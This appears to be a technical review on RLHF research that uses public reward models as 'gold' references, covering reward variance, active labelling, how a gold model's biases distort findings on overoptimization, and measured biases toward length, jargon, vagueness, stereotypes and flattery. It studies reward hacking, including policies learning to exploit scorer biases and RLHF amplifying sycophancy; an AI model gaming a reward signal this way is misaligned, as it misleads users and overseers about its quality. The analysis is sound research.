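$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

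which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy.

If all the likely responses score almost the same, the training gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also doesn't grow quickly once training begins, because its rate of change is tiny when the reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where V is the average reward variance at the start. This bound holds for both the gold score and the score being optimized.

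Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt equally often, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. If the scores were 0.001 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the variance would be a million times smaller and the lower bound on training time 100 times larger. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

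To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both properties. They took about 41,000 prompts with response pairs from UltraFeedback and set aside 80 per cent for training reward models. They replaced the original labels on these pairs with ArmoRM's, although ArmoRM had already been trained on some of UltraFeedback.

The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, which they first trained to follow instructions. They then trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy had written both responses, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM labelled both kinds. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts used for policy training. This model ranks every pair as ArmoRM does but gives responses to those prompts nearly equal scores.

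They put all the reward models on a common scale and trained the policy against each of them and against ArmoRM itself. For training they used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computation than PPO. ArmoRM scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
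| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Flattened copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The flattened copy raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the policy's ArmoRM score more than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the proxy's advantage faded, and the gold score levelled off sooner or could start to fall.

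Reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score being optimized after one epoch, and 0.83 with the rise in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the rise in ArmoRM's score, partly because the study included a perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues had deliberately designed to slow training. They note that the relationship can differ with other sets of reward models.

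They also repeated the experiment with a different gold model, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which they used for labelling, scoring and measuring accuracy. This checkpoint was also one of the four public reward models in the scorer-only experiment, so it appears in the paper both as a flawed proxy and as the ground truth. The repeat used a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, so the fair comparison is with their ArmoRM experiment on the same policy. Each cell below gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation with the gain in gold score after one epoch. Pearson measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman compares only their rank order.

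| Property of the reward model | ArmoRM as gold, Pythia-2.8B | ArmoRM as gold, Pythia-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B as gold, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.60 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.77 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 / −0.54 | −0.07 / −0.54 | −0.18 / −0.60 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

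Changing the gold model left most of these figures roughly the same. Changing the policy mattered more, since the linear correlation for reward variance halved between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-1B with ArmoRM as the gold model both times. The large exception was on-policy accuracy, whose rank correlation rose from almost zero to 0.77 when the gold model changed, making it the best single predictor by rank. A reader who saw only the ArmoRM results might conclude that on-policy accuracy hardly matters.

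All of these correlations are based on six reward models. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none in the table does. The link between variance and the score being optimized has stronger support, from a proof and from linear correlations of 0.94 with ArmoRM and 0.89 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B on Pythia-1B.

The main claim, that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, also doesn't require ArmoRM to match human preferences. It is about how a target relates to the models that imitate it, so ArmoRM only has to be a reasonably typical target. The claims about which public reward model suits which policy depend much more directly on how well ArmoRM's scores match human preferences.

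### Liu and colleagues: choosing which pairs to label

Liu and colleagues studied how to align a policy with as few preference labels as possible. Their method, SEA, chooses which pairs to send for labelling instead of sending whatever the policy writes. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B supplied the labels and judged the results. The checkpoint they link to appears to be the original release, from before Skywork AI removed training data that overlapped with RewardBench. The overlap probably made little difference to the model's judgements, since the original scores 73.1 on the newer RewardBench v2 and version 0.2 scores 71.8.

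The task was to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, the policy writes 20 candidate summaries. SEA keeps an ensemble of 20 small reward models, which share a frozen 0.4B language model, and picks one member at random. The summary that this member scores highest becomes the first of the pair. The method then looks for the summary b whose comparison with the first one, y, is most uncertain:

$$y'=\arg\max_{b}\;\mathrm{Var}_k\Big[\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,b)\big)\Big].$$

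The variance is taken over the ensemble members k. It is high when some members give y a high probability of winning and others give it a low one, so the label should show which predictions are right. Skywork-Reward labels the pair, and both the ensemble and the policy are trained on that label. After the first 1,000 samples, the ensemble supplies about 30 per cent of the policy's training labels, which further reduces the number of queries to Skywork-Reward.

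Each run had a budget of 50,000 queries. The labels for one run would have cost $15,000 at the 30 cents a comparison that Dubois and colleagues paid. Liu and colleagues made three runs of every experiment, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

The experiments compared SEA with passive online training, which labels two ordinary samples from the policy, and with two earlier active exploration methods, APL and XPO. With DPO as the training method, SEA had the highest win rates at all three model sizes and needed a fifth to a half as many queries to reach a given win rate. APL learned faster than passive training at 1B but only barely faster at 6.9B. XPO ended slightly ahead of passive training at 1B and behind it at the larger sizes.

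Because a reward model is more consistent than people are, Liu and colleagues ran another comparison using preferences from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. SEA still came first, but the learning curves were noisier and the two previous methods reversed their earlier behavior. APL started fast but fell behind passive training, while XPO became stable and finished ahead of it.

The evidence for SEA is thus better than the evidence for the order of its rivals, since the choice between APL and XPO depends on the source of labels. The experiment doesn't establish why, because GPT-4o-mini differs from Skywork-Reward in both its preferences and its randomness. The paper also doesn't specify whether GPT-4o-mini judged the final win rates or only supplied the training labels.

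### Findings that rest on a gold reward model

Razin and colleagues justify their use of ArmoRM by citing seven earlier works that simulated human preferences with a reward model. These include the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Coste and colleagues, as well as others that compare online with offline training or examine whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. The practice therefore extends well beyond research on overoptimization, though the list was not meant to measure how common it is.

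The table gathers the cases described so far in which a public checkpoint served as the gold model.

| Study | Gold model | Role | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Labeller and scorer | Cautious ensembles of proxies reduce overoptimization |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Labeller and scorer | Choosing pairs actively cuts the number of labels needed |
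| Razin and colleagues, 2025, main experiment | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Labeller, scorer and reference for accuracy | An accurate reward model with low variance trains a policy slowly |
| Razin and colleagues, 2025, repeat | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | Labeller, scorer and reference for accuracy | Variance and accuracy together still predict gains, but less closely |
| Razin and colleagues, 2025, public reward models | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scorer and reference for accuracy | The best reward model depends on the starting policy |
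| Ackermann and colleagues, 2025 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Labeller, scorer and reference for accuracy | Correcting the proxy as the policy changes improves the policy |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Labeller and scorer | Gains grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels |

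## How an error in the gold model passes into the results

Each study in the table above reads a checkpoint's score as the quality of a response. If the checkpoint is wrong, the damage depends on the kind of error. Let $h$ be the value that people on average place on a response, $g$ its gold score and $p$ its proxy score, all on one scale, and write

$$g = h + b, \qquad p = g + z.$$

Here $b$ is the gold model's error, and $z$ is the proxy's error in imitating the gold model. An experiment without human raters yields $g$ and $p$ for every response, so researchers can calculate $z$ but not $b$.

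### Random error

If the error $b$ varies randomly between responses and averages zero, it mostly cancels out over many prompts. If $h$ has a variance of 1 and $b$ a variance of 0.25, the average gold score over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.032 for a perfect gold model. Using 25 per cent more prompts makes up the difference. Scoring the same responses again doesn't help, because the gold model's weights are fixed and it gives each response the same score every time.

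Win rates suffer more, because random error pulls them towards 50 per cent. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer method A to method B, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares of A's and B's true wins that the gold model gets right. Then

$$\text{reported win rate of A} = w\,q_A + (1-w)(1-q_B).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for LLM judges that mark answers right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that it also covers win rates. If the gold model is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever method gave the better answer, a true win rate of 56 per cent comes out as 53.6 per cent. The better method still leads, but detecting the lead takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. Random error therefore does the most harm to findings of no difference,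 because two methods that look tied may differ.

Averaging over several gold models reduces random error, but only if their errors are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the number of LLM judges in a majority vote mattered less than how much their errors depended on one another. Mixing judges from different model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

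### A bias that all methods share

Suppose the gold model adds half a point to every answer written as a numbered list. If methods A and B write lists equally often, the error cancels out of the comparison.

The same bias can still distort a curve, because optimization may change how often the policy writes lists or how long its answers are. Suppose human value follows the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, so that $h = d(1-0.2d)$. Human value then peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. If answers grow longer as optimization proceeds and the gold model overrates them by $0.3d$, the gold score is $d(1.3-0.2d)$, which peaks at d = 3.25, or about 105,000 samples. A researcher who stopped at the gold peak would draw 75 times as many samples as necessary and get slightly worse answers, with a human value of 1.14 instead of 1.25. The gold score would still rank two methods correctly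 if both had the same bias at each distance.

Equal bias is a strong assumption, and it can fail without any obvious sign. Fiedler had two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark maths answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' raw marks put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

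### A bias that favours one method

Suppose people prefer method A's answers to method B's in 48 per cent of comparisons. The gold model gives higher scores to A's style, so it mislabels only 10 per cent of the comparisons A truly wins but 25 per cent of those B truly wins. Out of 1,000 comparisons, A truly wins 480, and the gold model labels 432 of them correctly. B truly wins 520, and the gold model labels 130 of them as wins for A. A's reported win rate is therefore 56 per cent.

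In this example the gold model matches human preferences on 82 per cent of pairs, which would be an excellent result for a public checkpoint. A would win under this model whenever people preferred A in more than 38 per cent of comparisons. With 805 comparisons, the reported rate is about 3.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, so an ordinary significance test would support the wrong conclusion, and a larger test set would strengthen that support.

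*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for rankings built from pairwise verdicts. If the judge's bias towards the worse item is larger than the better item's lead in quality, the worse item ranks above the better one, and more comparisons do not correct this. The paper tests this on sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct, with the wordiness of each answer chosen independently of its quality. Ranking answers by their number of wins, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, recovered only half of the five best answers, and more comparisons did not help.

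Fiedler found that two judges reversed the ranking of two real models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower in the judges' raw marks. Both judges marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, although one of the judges belongs to the Gemma family.

In preference data, error rates also vary with the models being compared. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether confidence intervals around raw win rates contained the win rates from human labels. They almost always did when GPT-5.2 judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel out, but they never did when GPT-4o-mini judged the same model. These measurements all come from LLM judges, but the arithmetic is the same when a reward model picks the winning answer.

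### A bias that the proxy learns

A proxy trained on gold labels can learn the gold model's consistent errors along with its sound judgements. Suppose $h$, $b$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. In the noise model of Gao and colleagues, a gain in proxy score divides between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances. Applied first to the gold score and then to human value, this gives

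$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\frac{1.25}{1.5}\approx 83\%, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\frac{1}{1.5}\approx 67\%.$$

When responses are selected to score 3 points above average on the proxy, their gold scores are about 2.5 points above average and their human value is 2 points above average. The researcher sees the half-point gap between the proxy and gold scores, which comes from $z$, and calls it overoptimization. The gold score also includes half a point from $b$, which the researcher counts as quality.

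A remedy for overoptimization can make a study's results look better than they are. If it removed $z$ completely, all of the proxy gain would appear in the gold score and the researcher would report the problem solved, even though only 80 per cent of the gain would have value to people. An ensemble of proxies trained on the same gold labels does something like this.

This calculation assumes that the proxy has learned $b$. If the gold model's errors follow no pattern, the proxy cannot predict them, so selecting for a high proxy score does not select for them. The gold score then gives the right average gain, with some extra noise. A simple, consistent preference, such as one for long answers, is therefore more likely to distort the results than a larger amount of random error.

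The example also favours the gold model, because its variances imply that the model and people agree on 85 per cent of pairs. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, used ArmoRM to label training pairs and compared some of its labels with the majority choice of three human evaluators. The labels matched the majority choice in 71.4 per cent of cases. In the normal model, that rate would make the variance of $b$ about 1.6 times that of $h$, but this is an upper estimate, because human votes contain errors too. The sample had only 30 examples, so the true agreement could be anywhere from about 53 to 85 per cent.

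Deterministic labels can strengthen a small bias in the gold model. If people value two answers equally but the gold model overrates one by 0.1, that answer wins 52.5 per cent of the time when the researcher draws labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. It wins every time under Gao and colleagues' deterministic rule. The rule has this effect only on close pairs, where a small bias can change which answer scores higher.

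*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result about labellers who favour answers that agree with the user. If data is unlimited and the reward model's formula fits the labellers' choices, one statistic of their average bias determines whether the learned reward also favours agreement. Deterministic gold labels don't meet the second condition, because the Bradley–Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly 1.

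Collecting more gold labels cannot reveal the bias. If the gold model $g$ rewards numbered lists, its labels are the same whether people like lists or are indifferent to them and $g$ overrates them. The proxies and every curve in the paper are also the same. Xu and colleagues prove this for models that try to separate an item's quality from a judge's taste for some feature of it. Raising the assumed taste and lowering the quality of every item with that feature to compensate leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed strength of bias fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

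The gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't reveal the bias either, since $p-g=z$. In the normal example, the proxy agrees with the gold model on 87 per cent of pairs and with people on 80 per cent.

### When one model is both labeller and scorer

If the same model labels the training pairs and scores the finished policies, the method that best recovers that model's preferences wins. Suppose method A raises quality as people judge it by 2.0 points and also learns to exploit the gold model's bias toward lists, which adds 0.5 to its score. Method B raises quality by 2.2 points but learns less of the bias, which adds only 0.1. The gold model scores A at 2.5 and B at 2.3, so B loses because it learned less of the bias, even though people would prefer it. A method that detects and ignores mistaken labels would also lose points for ignoring the gold model's own mistakes.

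A separate scorer helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the labeller's. In the normal example, a second gold model with an independent error of the same size would show 67 per cent of the proxy gain as real, which is the correct human share. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would show 80 per cent, hardly better than the 83 per cent from using one model as both labeller and scorer. Two checkpoints trained on similar preference data could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

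Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much LLM judges favour models trained on their own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B (a "student") on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 23.6 per cent of the average. If the average was 50 per cent, a student won about 62 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other judge. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the excess was practically zero.

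In another version of the experiment, closer to the design of RLHF studies, the judges only labelled preference pairs, and the students trained on them with DPO. The excess fell to 5.2 per cent, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6 and 47.4 per cent. Many published comparisons between training methods depend on differences no larger than that. A study with a gold reward model might show a larger effect, because policies often train for much longer against the proxy, but Li and colleagues tested only LLM judges.

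The judges identified their students' answers only about as accurately as guessing, so they did not seem to recognize them. A small classifier trained for the task got 82 per cent right, so the answers did contain detectable traces of their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Li and colleagues also found more leakage in smaller students and suggest that they mostly learn frequent features, such as format. The small proxies in RLHF experiments may do the same.

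Some researchers now address circularity openly. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that grade research reports, takes its labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and acknowledges that this could distort the evaluation of other language models. It also reports that reward models that share no architecture or training data with those judges rank consistently across the two parts of the benchmark. This is some evidence that the rankings don't depend on a model's relation to the judges, but it would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

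### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked whether a more accurate proxy produces a better policy. They assembled about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They randomly flipped a different share of the training labels for each model. They then used each model as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

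For each combination, they measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the responses in RewardBench the same way. They also optimized a policy against each reward model, using best-of-n with up to 1,280 samples and PPO without a KL penalty. To measure what the proxy cost, they calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and the gold model directly. A value of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold model, and 0 means that it achieved nothing. Wen and colleagues call this a measure of policy regret, though higher values are better.

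| Relation between accuracy and policy regret | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |

More accurate proxies generally did better, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The PPO figures are also unstable. An appendix gives a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for what appears to be the same setting, with the same reward models and no KL penalty.

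Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if the proxy were simply the gold score plus normal noise. They solved the equation numerically, but it has a simple form. With standard deviations $\sigma_g$ for the gold score and $\sigma_z$ for the noise,

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_g}.$$

An accuracy of 75 per cent would mean that half of the proxy gain was real. Several of the combinations were far from this curve, so not all of the proxies' errors were of this simple kind.

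The choice of gold model changed the curves, even though both gold models had the same base model and the same prompts and responses in their training data. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n optimization increased. When it was trained with 15 per cent of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for almost every proxy. The choice of gold model would therefore determine whether a researcher concluded that overoptimization is a minor problem at this scale.

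Wen and colleagues never compared the ten reward models with people, so these results don't directly test a mistaken choice of gold model. But the 90 combinations cover every case in which one of the ten represents what people want and a researcher mistakenly adopts another as the gold model. The results suggest that agreement between the two models would predict the resulting regret only moderately well. The regret would also depend on which of the two was right. Agreement is the same whichever model is the gold, but regret showed no obvious symmetry when a proxy and a gold model swapped roles.

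The experiment probably understates what a biased checkpoint could do. Flipping labels at random doesn't teach a reward model to prefer any particular style, and real checkpoints differ in base model and data as well as in noise. In a further test, using best-of-n, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted regret much less well among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes trained on the same data. They did not compare competing training methods, so their results don't show how often a wrong gold model would reverse a ranking.

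### True by definition

A good reply to much of this is that Gao and colleagues define the ground truth in their experiment as the gold model's output, so $b$ is zero within the experiment. To study how a learned imitation of a target breaks down under optimization, researchers need a target that stays fixed and is complex enough that the imitation is imperfect. The target doesn't have to match human preferences. Human labels would make some of these experiments worse, because the researcher could no longer tell the proxy's errors from inconsistency among the raters.

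Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, support this defence with some evidence from mathematics, where answers can be checked. They used each of 14 public reward models to choose among 1,024 answers to every problem in MATH500, a standard test set. They measured each model's overoptimization as the area between its proxy curve and the true curve, divided by the area under the true curve. They calculated this once with a public Skywork model as the gold standard and once with actual correctness.

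The study compared 16 ways of building a reward-model benchmark to find which best predicts overoptimization. With answers from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the designs ranked almost identically under the gold model and under actual correctness, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. The strength of the relationship changed more, as every design's $r^2$ was higher under actual correctness, by up to 0.11. With answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all the values were within 0.01 of each other, and only two practically tied designs changed order.

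This case is favourable because Kim and colleagues chose the gold model that did best at picking correct answers and used it only to score the results. The 14 reward models had not been trained on its labels, which ruled out the circularity described above. Gold models for helpfulness or tone have usually not passed a comparable test.

The defence also covers only claims about the experiment's target. ArmoRM's score is enough to test whether a method recovers ArmoRM's preferences with fewer labels, but $b$ matters again if a paper claims that the method produces more helpful answers. Even questions about dynamics can depend on properties of the target, as AlpacaFarm showed when overoptimization disappeared under a single GPT-4 prompt.

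### Which findings are most exposed

Theorems are the results least affected by an error in the gold model. For example, the bound by Razin and colleagues on how slowly a policy learns from nearly equal rewards holds for any gold model. A biased checkpoint can only make an experiment a poor illustration of a theorem or violate one of the theorem's assumptions, such as the normal distribution of gold scores in the proof by Aouad and colleagues.

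The general shape of a curve is moderately sensitive to errors in the gold model. Overoptimization is a secure finding, since it appeared with different gold models and with the human raters of Stiennon and colleagues. The position of the peak is much less secure. So is a claim that some procedure shows no decline, since the gold model may give higher scores to changes that people would dislike.

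The gold model almost always affects numerical results, such as fitted values of α and β, percentage gains, recommended KL penalties and the number of labels a method saves. These numbers are useful for comparing conditions within one experiment, but a developer who applies them to human preferences is assuming that $b$ behaves like $h$ throughout the optimization.

The effect on rankings of methods is harder to predict, because a gold model can get every score wrong and still order the methods correctly. The order of two methods is wrong when the winner's average $b$ exceeds the loser's by more than its lead in gold score. Two variants of one algorithm that produce answers of similar length and format probably receive similar errors, so even a modest lead may be sound. The risk is greater when the methods' answers are written differently, and AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt reversed the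 order of best-of-n and PPO.

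## What biases the checkpoints used as gold are known to have

An experiment that uses a reward model as gold cannot measure that model's own errors, but other researchers have tested some of the same checkpoints directly. To see how strongly a feature affects the score, they usually compare two texts that differ only in that feature and count how often the text with the feature scores higher. Whether the effect is an error depends on which text in each pair people prefer, and only some of the studies asked people.

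### Stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for social bias and examined five of them closely. Two of the five, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, were the most downloaded dedicated reward models in the pool. One test used StereoSet, a dataset that gives each short text a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Skywork-Reward scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 64 per cent of gender pairs and 58 per cent of profession pairs, but in only 43 per cent of race pairs and 40 per cent of religion pairs. The religion figure comes from only 78 pairs and could be chance. These opposite tendencies cancelled out in the total, which was 51 per cent over 2,123 pairs. ArmoRM scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 67 per cent of gender pairs and 61 per cent of profession pairs.

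WinoGender, another test of gender bias, uses pairs of sentences about people at work that differ only in the pronoun. Skywork-Reward gave the male version the higher score in 73 per cent of 240 pairs, while ArmoRM split them almost evenly. ArmoRM showed the least bias of the five models on this test, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

The wording of the prompt also affects how biased a checkpoint appears. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork-Reward's preference for male pronouns fell from 73 to 61 per cent. On one set of moral judgements, a similar change raised the accuracy of INF-ORM-70B, another of the five, from 39 to over 99 per cent. A study that uses a different prompt format may therefore face a larger or smaller bias than the one reported.

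Either checkpoint would be a poor scorer for comparing methods that reduce gender stereotypes, since the most effective method could get a lower reward for reducing them. ArmoRM is also a risky labeller for research on harmlessness training. Given pairs of safe and unsafe answers, it picked the safe one 85 per cent of the time overall but only 76 per cent when the harm was discrimination. Skywork-Reward did better, at 92 per cent overall and 86 per cent for discrimination.

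A gold model chosen for its low stereotype score can have another fault. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five models that clearly favoured anti-stereotypes overall, but it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs, compared with about 13 per cent for ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward. With the explicit instruction, InternLM2-7B behaved much like the others, so this fault also depends on the prompt.

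Ghazaryan and Dönmez show which way the scores lean on single sentences, but they did not ask people to judge the pairs, and they did not train policies. It is unknown how much the same tendency would change the average score of full chatbot answers.

### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten leading public reward models, including ArmoRM and three Skywork-Reward checkpoints. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

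The human opinions came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on about 7,500 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, which means the model and the users put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 64 per cent of the time. Two reward models agreed about 78 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the users were volunteers who also saw pictures, and the checkpoints were not trained to rank unrelated items such as "Gravity" and "Sliced bread".

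Users and models still ranked some terms very differently. Users ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the models' average rank was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, where the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. A gold model with this bias could mislead a study of excessive refusals, because a policy that avoided mentioning such groups would score better than one that answered questions about them normally.

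They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best. A preference for common words would work against methods meant to keep a policy's language varied.

The same group (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of the difference between "love" and "freedom" in a later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models and scored nouns that psychologists had classified as expressing agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower.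 On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. To find out whether preference data removes it, the group trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 pairs used to train the Skywork v0.2 checkpoints, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen2.5 still differed from the others.

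This bias would matter most in comparisons of policies with different base models, especially on prompts about careers, relationships or what makes a good life, because a Llama-based gold model may score a Llama policy higher for sharing its inherited values. It would matter much less in a comparison of two training methods applied to the same policy. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers. In the 2025 study, searches for high-scoring sequences of several words produced similar patterns, but nobody has measured how much the bias contributes to the score of a full-length answer.

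### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on style because it compares checkpoints with human votes on the same pairs. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as extra length, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites were compared with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

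The four checkpoints tested were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and two smaller models from the GRM series, all trained on the Skywork v0.2 data. The table gives their average, so an individual checkpoint may do better or worse.

| Feature added | Checkpoints chose it | People chose it | Study that the difference would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | Comparison of length-control methods |
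| Jargon | 48% | 21% | Comparison of methods for writing plainly |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much less often | Comparison of methods for accurate, specific answers |
| List format | 90% | About as often | Little risk on average |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | Study of how RLHF produces flattery |

The length bias is large enough to reverse a finding if two methods' answers differ only in this kind of padding. The checkpoints would score jargon and plain language almost equally, although people clearly prefer plain language. They would also reward a policy for being vague to avoid errors. The comparison with human votes is a little weaker for vagueness, because the questions needed expert knowledge and the researchers voted themselves.

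The results for lists and flattery suggest that checkpoints don't always exaggerate human preferences. The checkpoints chose the list in 90 per cent of pairs, but people liked lists just as much, and the two disagreed on only about 13 per cent of pairs. The checkpoints were slightly less susceptible to flattery than people, while three commercial LLM judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A researcher who used one of these checkpoints to study how RLHF makes policies flatter their users might therefore find less flattery than real raters would produce, and one who used an LLM judge might find more. Although the checkpoints and people favoured flattery at similar average rates, the checkpoints went against the human majority on about 41 per cent of the flattery pairs.

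The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs where only one answer had list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. Reward models seem to amplify these moderate tendencies. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choices made on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for the checkpoints and −0.12 for people.

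ArmoRM was not in that study, but *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested it for formatting bias. For each formatting feature, the paper compared ArmoRM's scores for 200 answers with and without the feature. ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher in 98 per cent of pairs, and the version without web links higher in 73 per cent. It was neutral on lists, scoring the version with them higher in 50.5 per cent.

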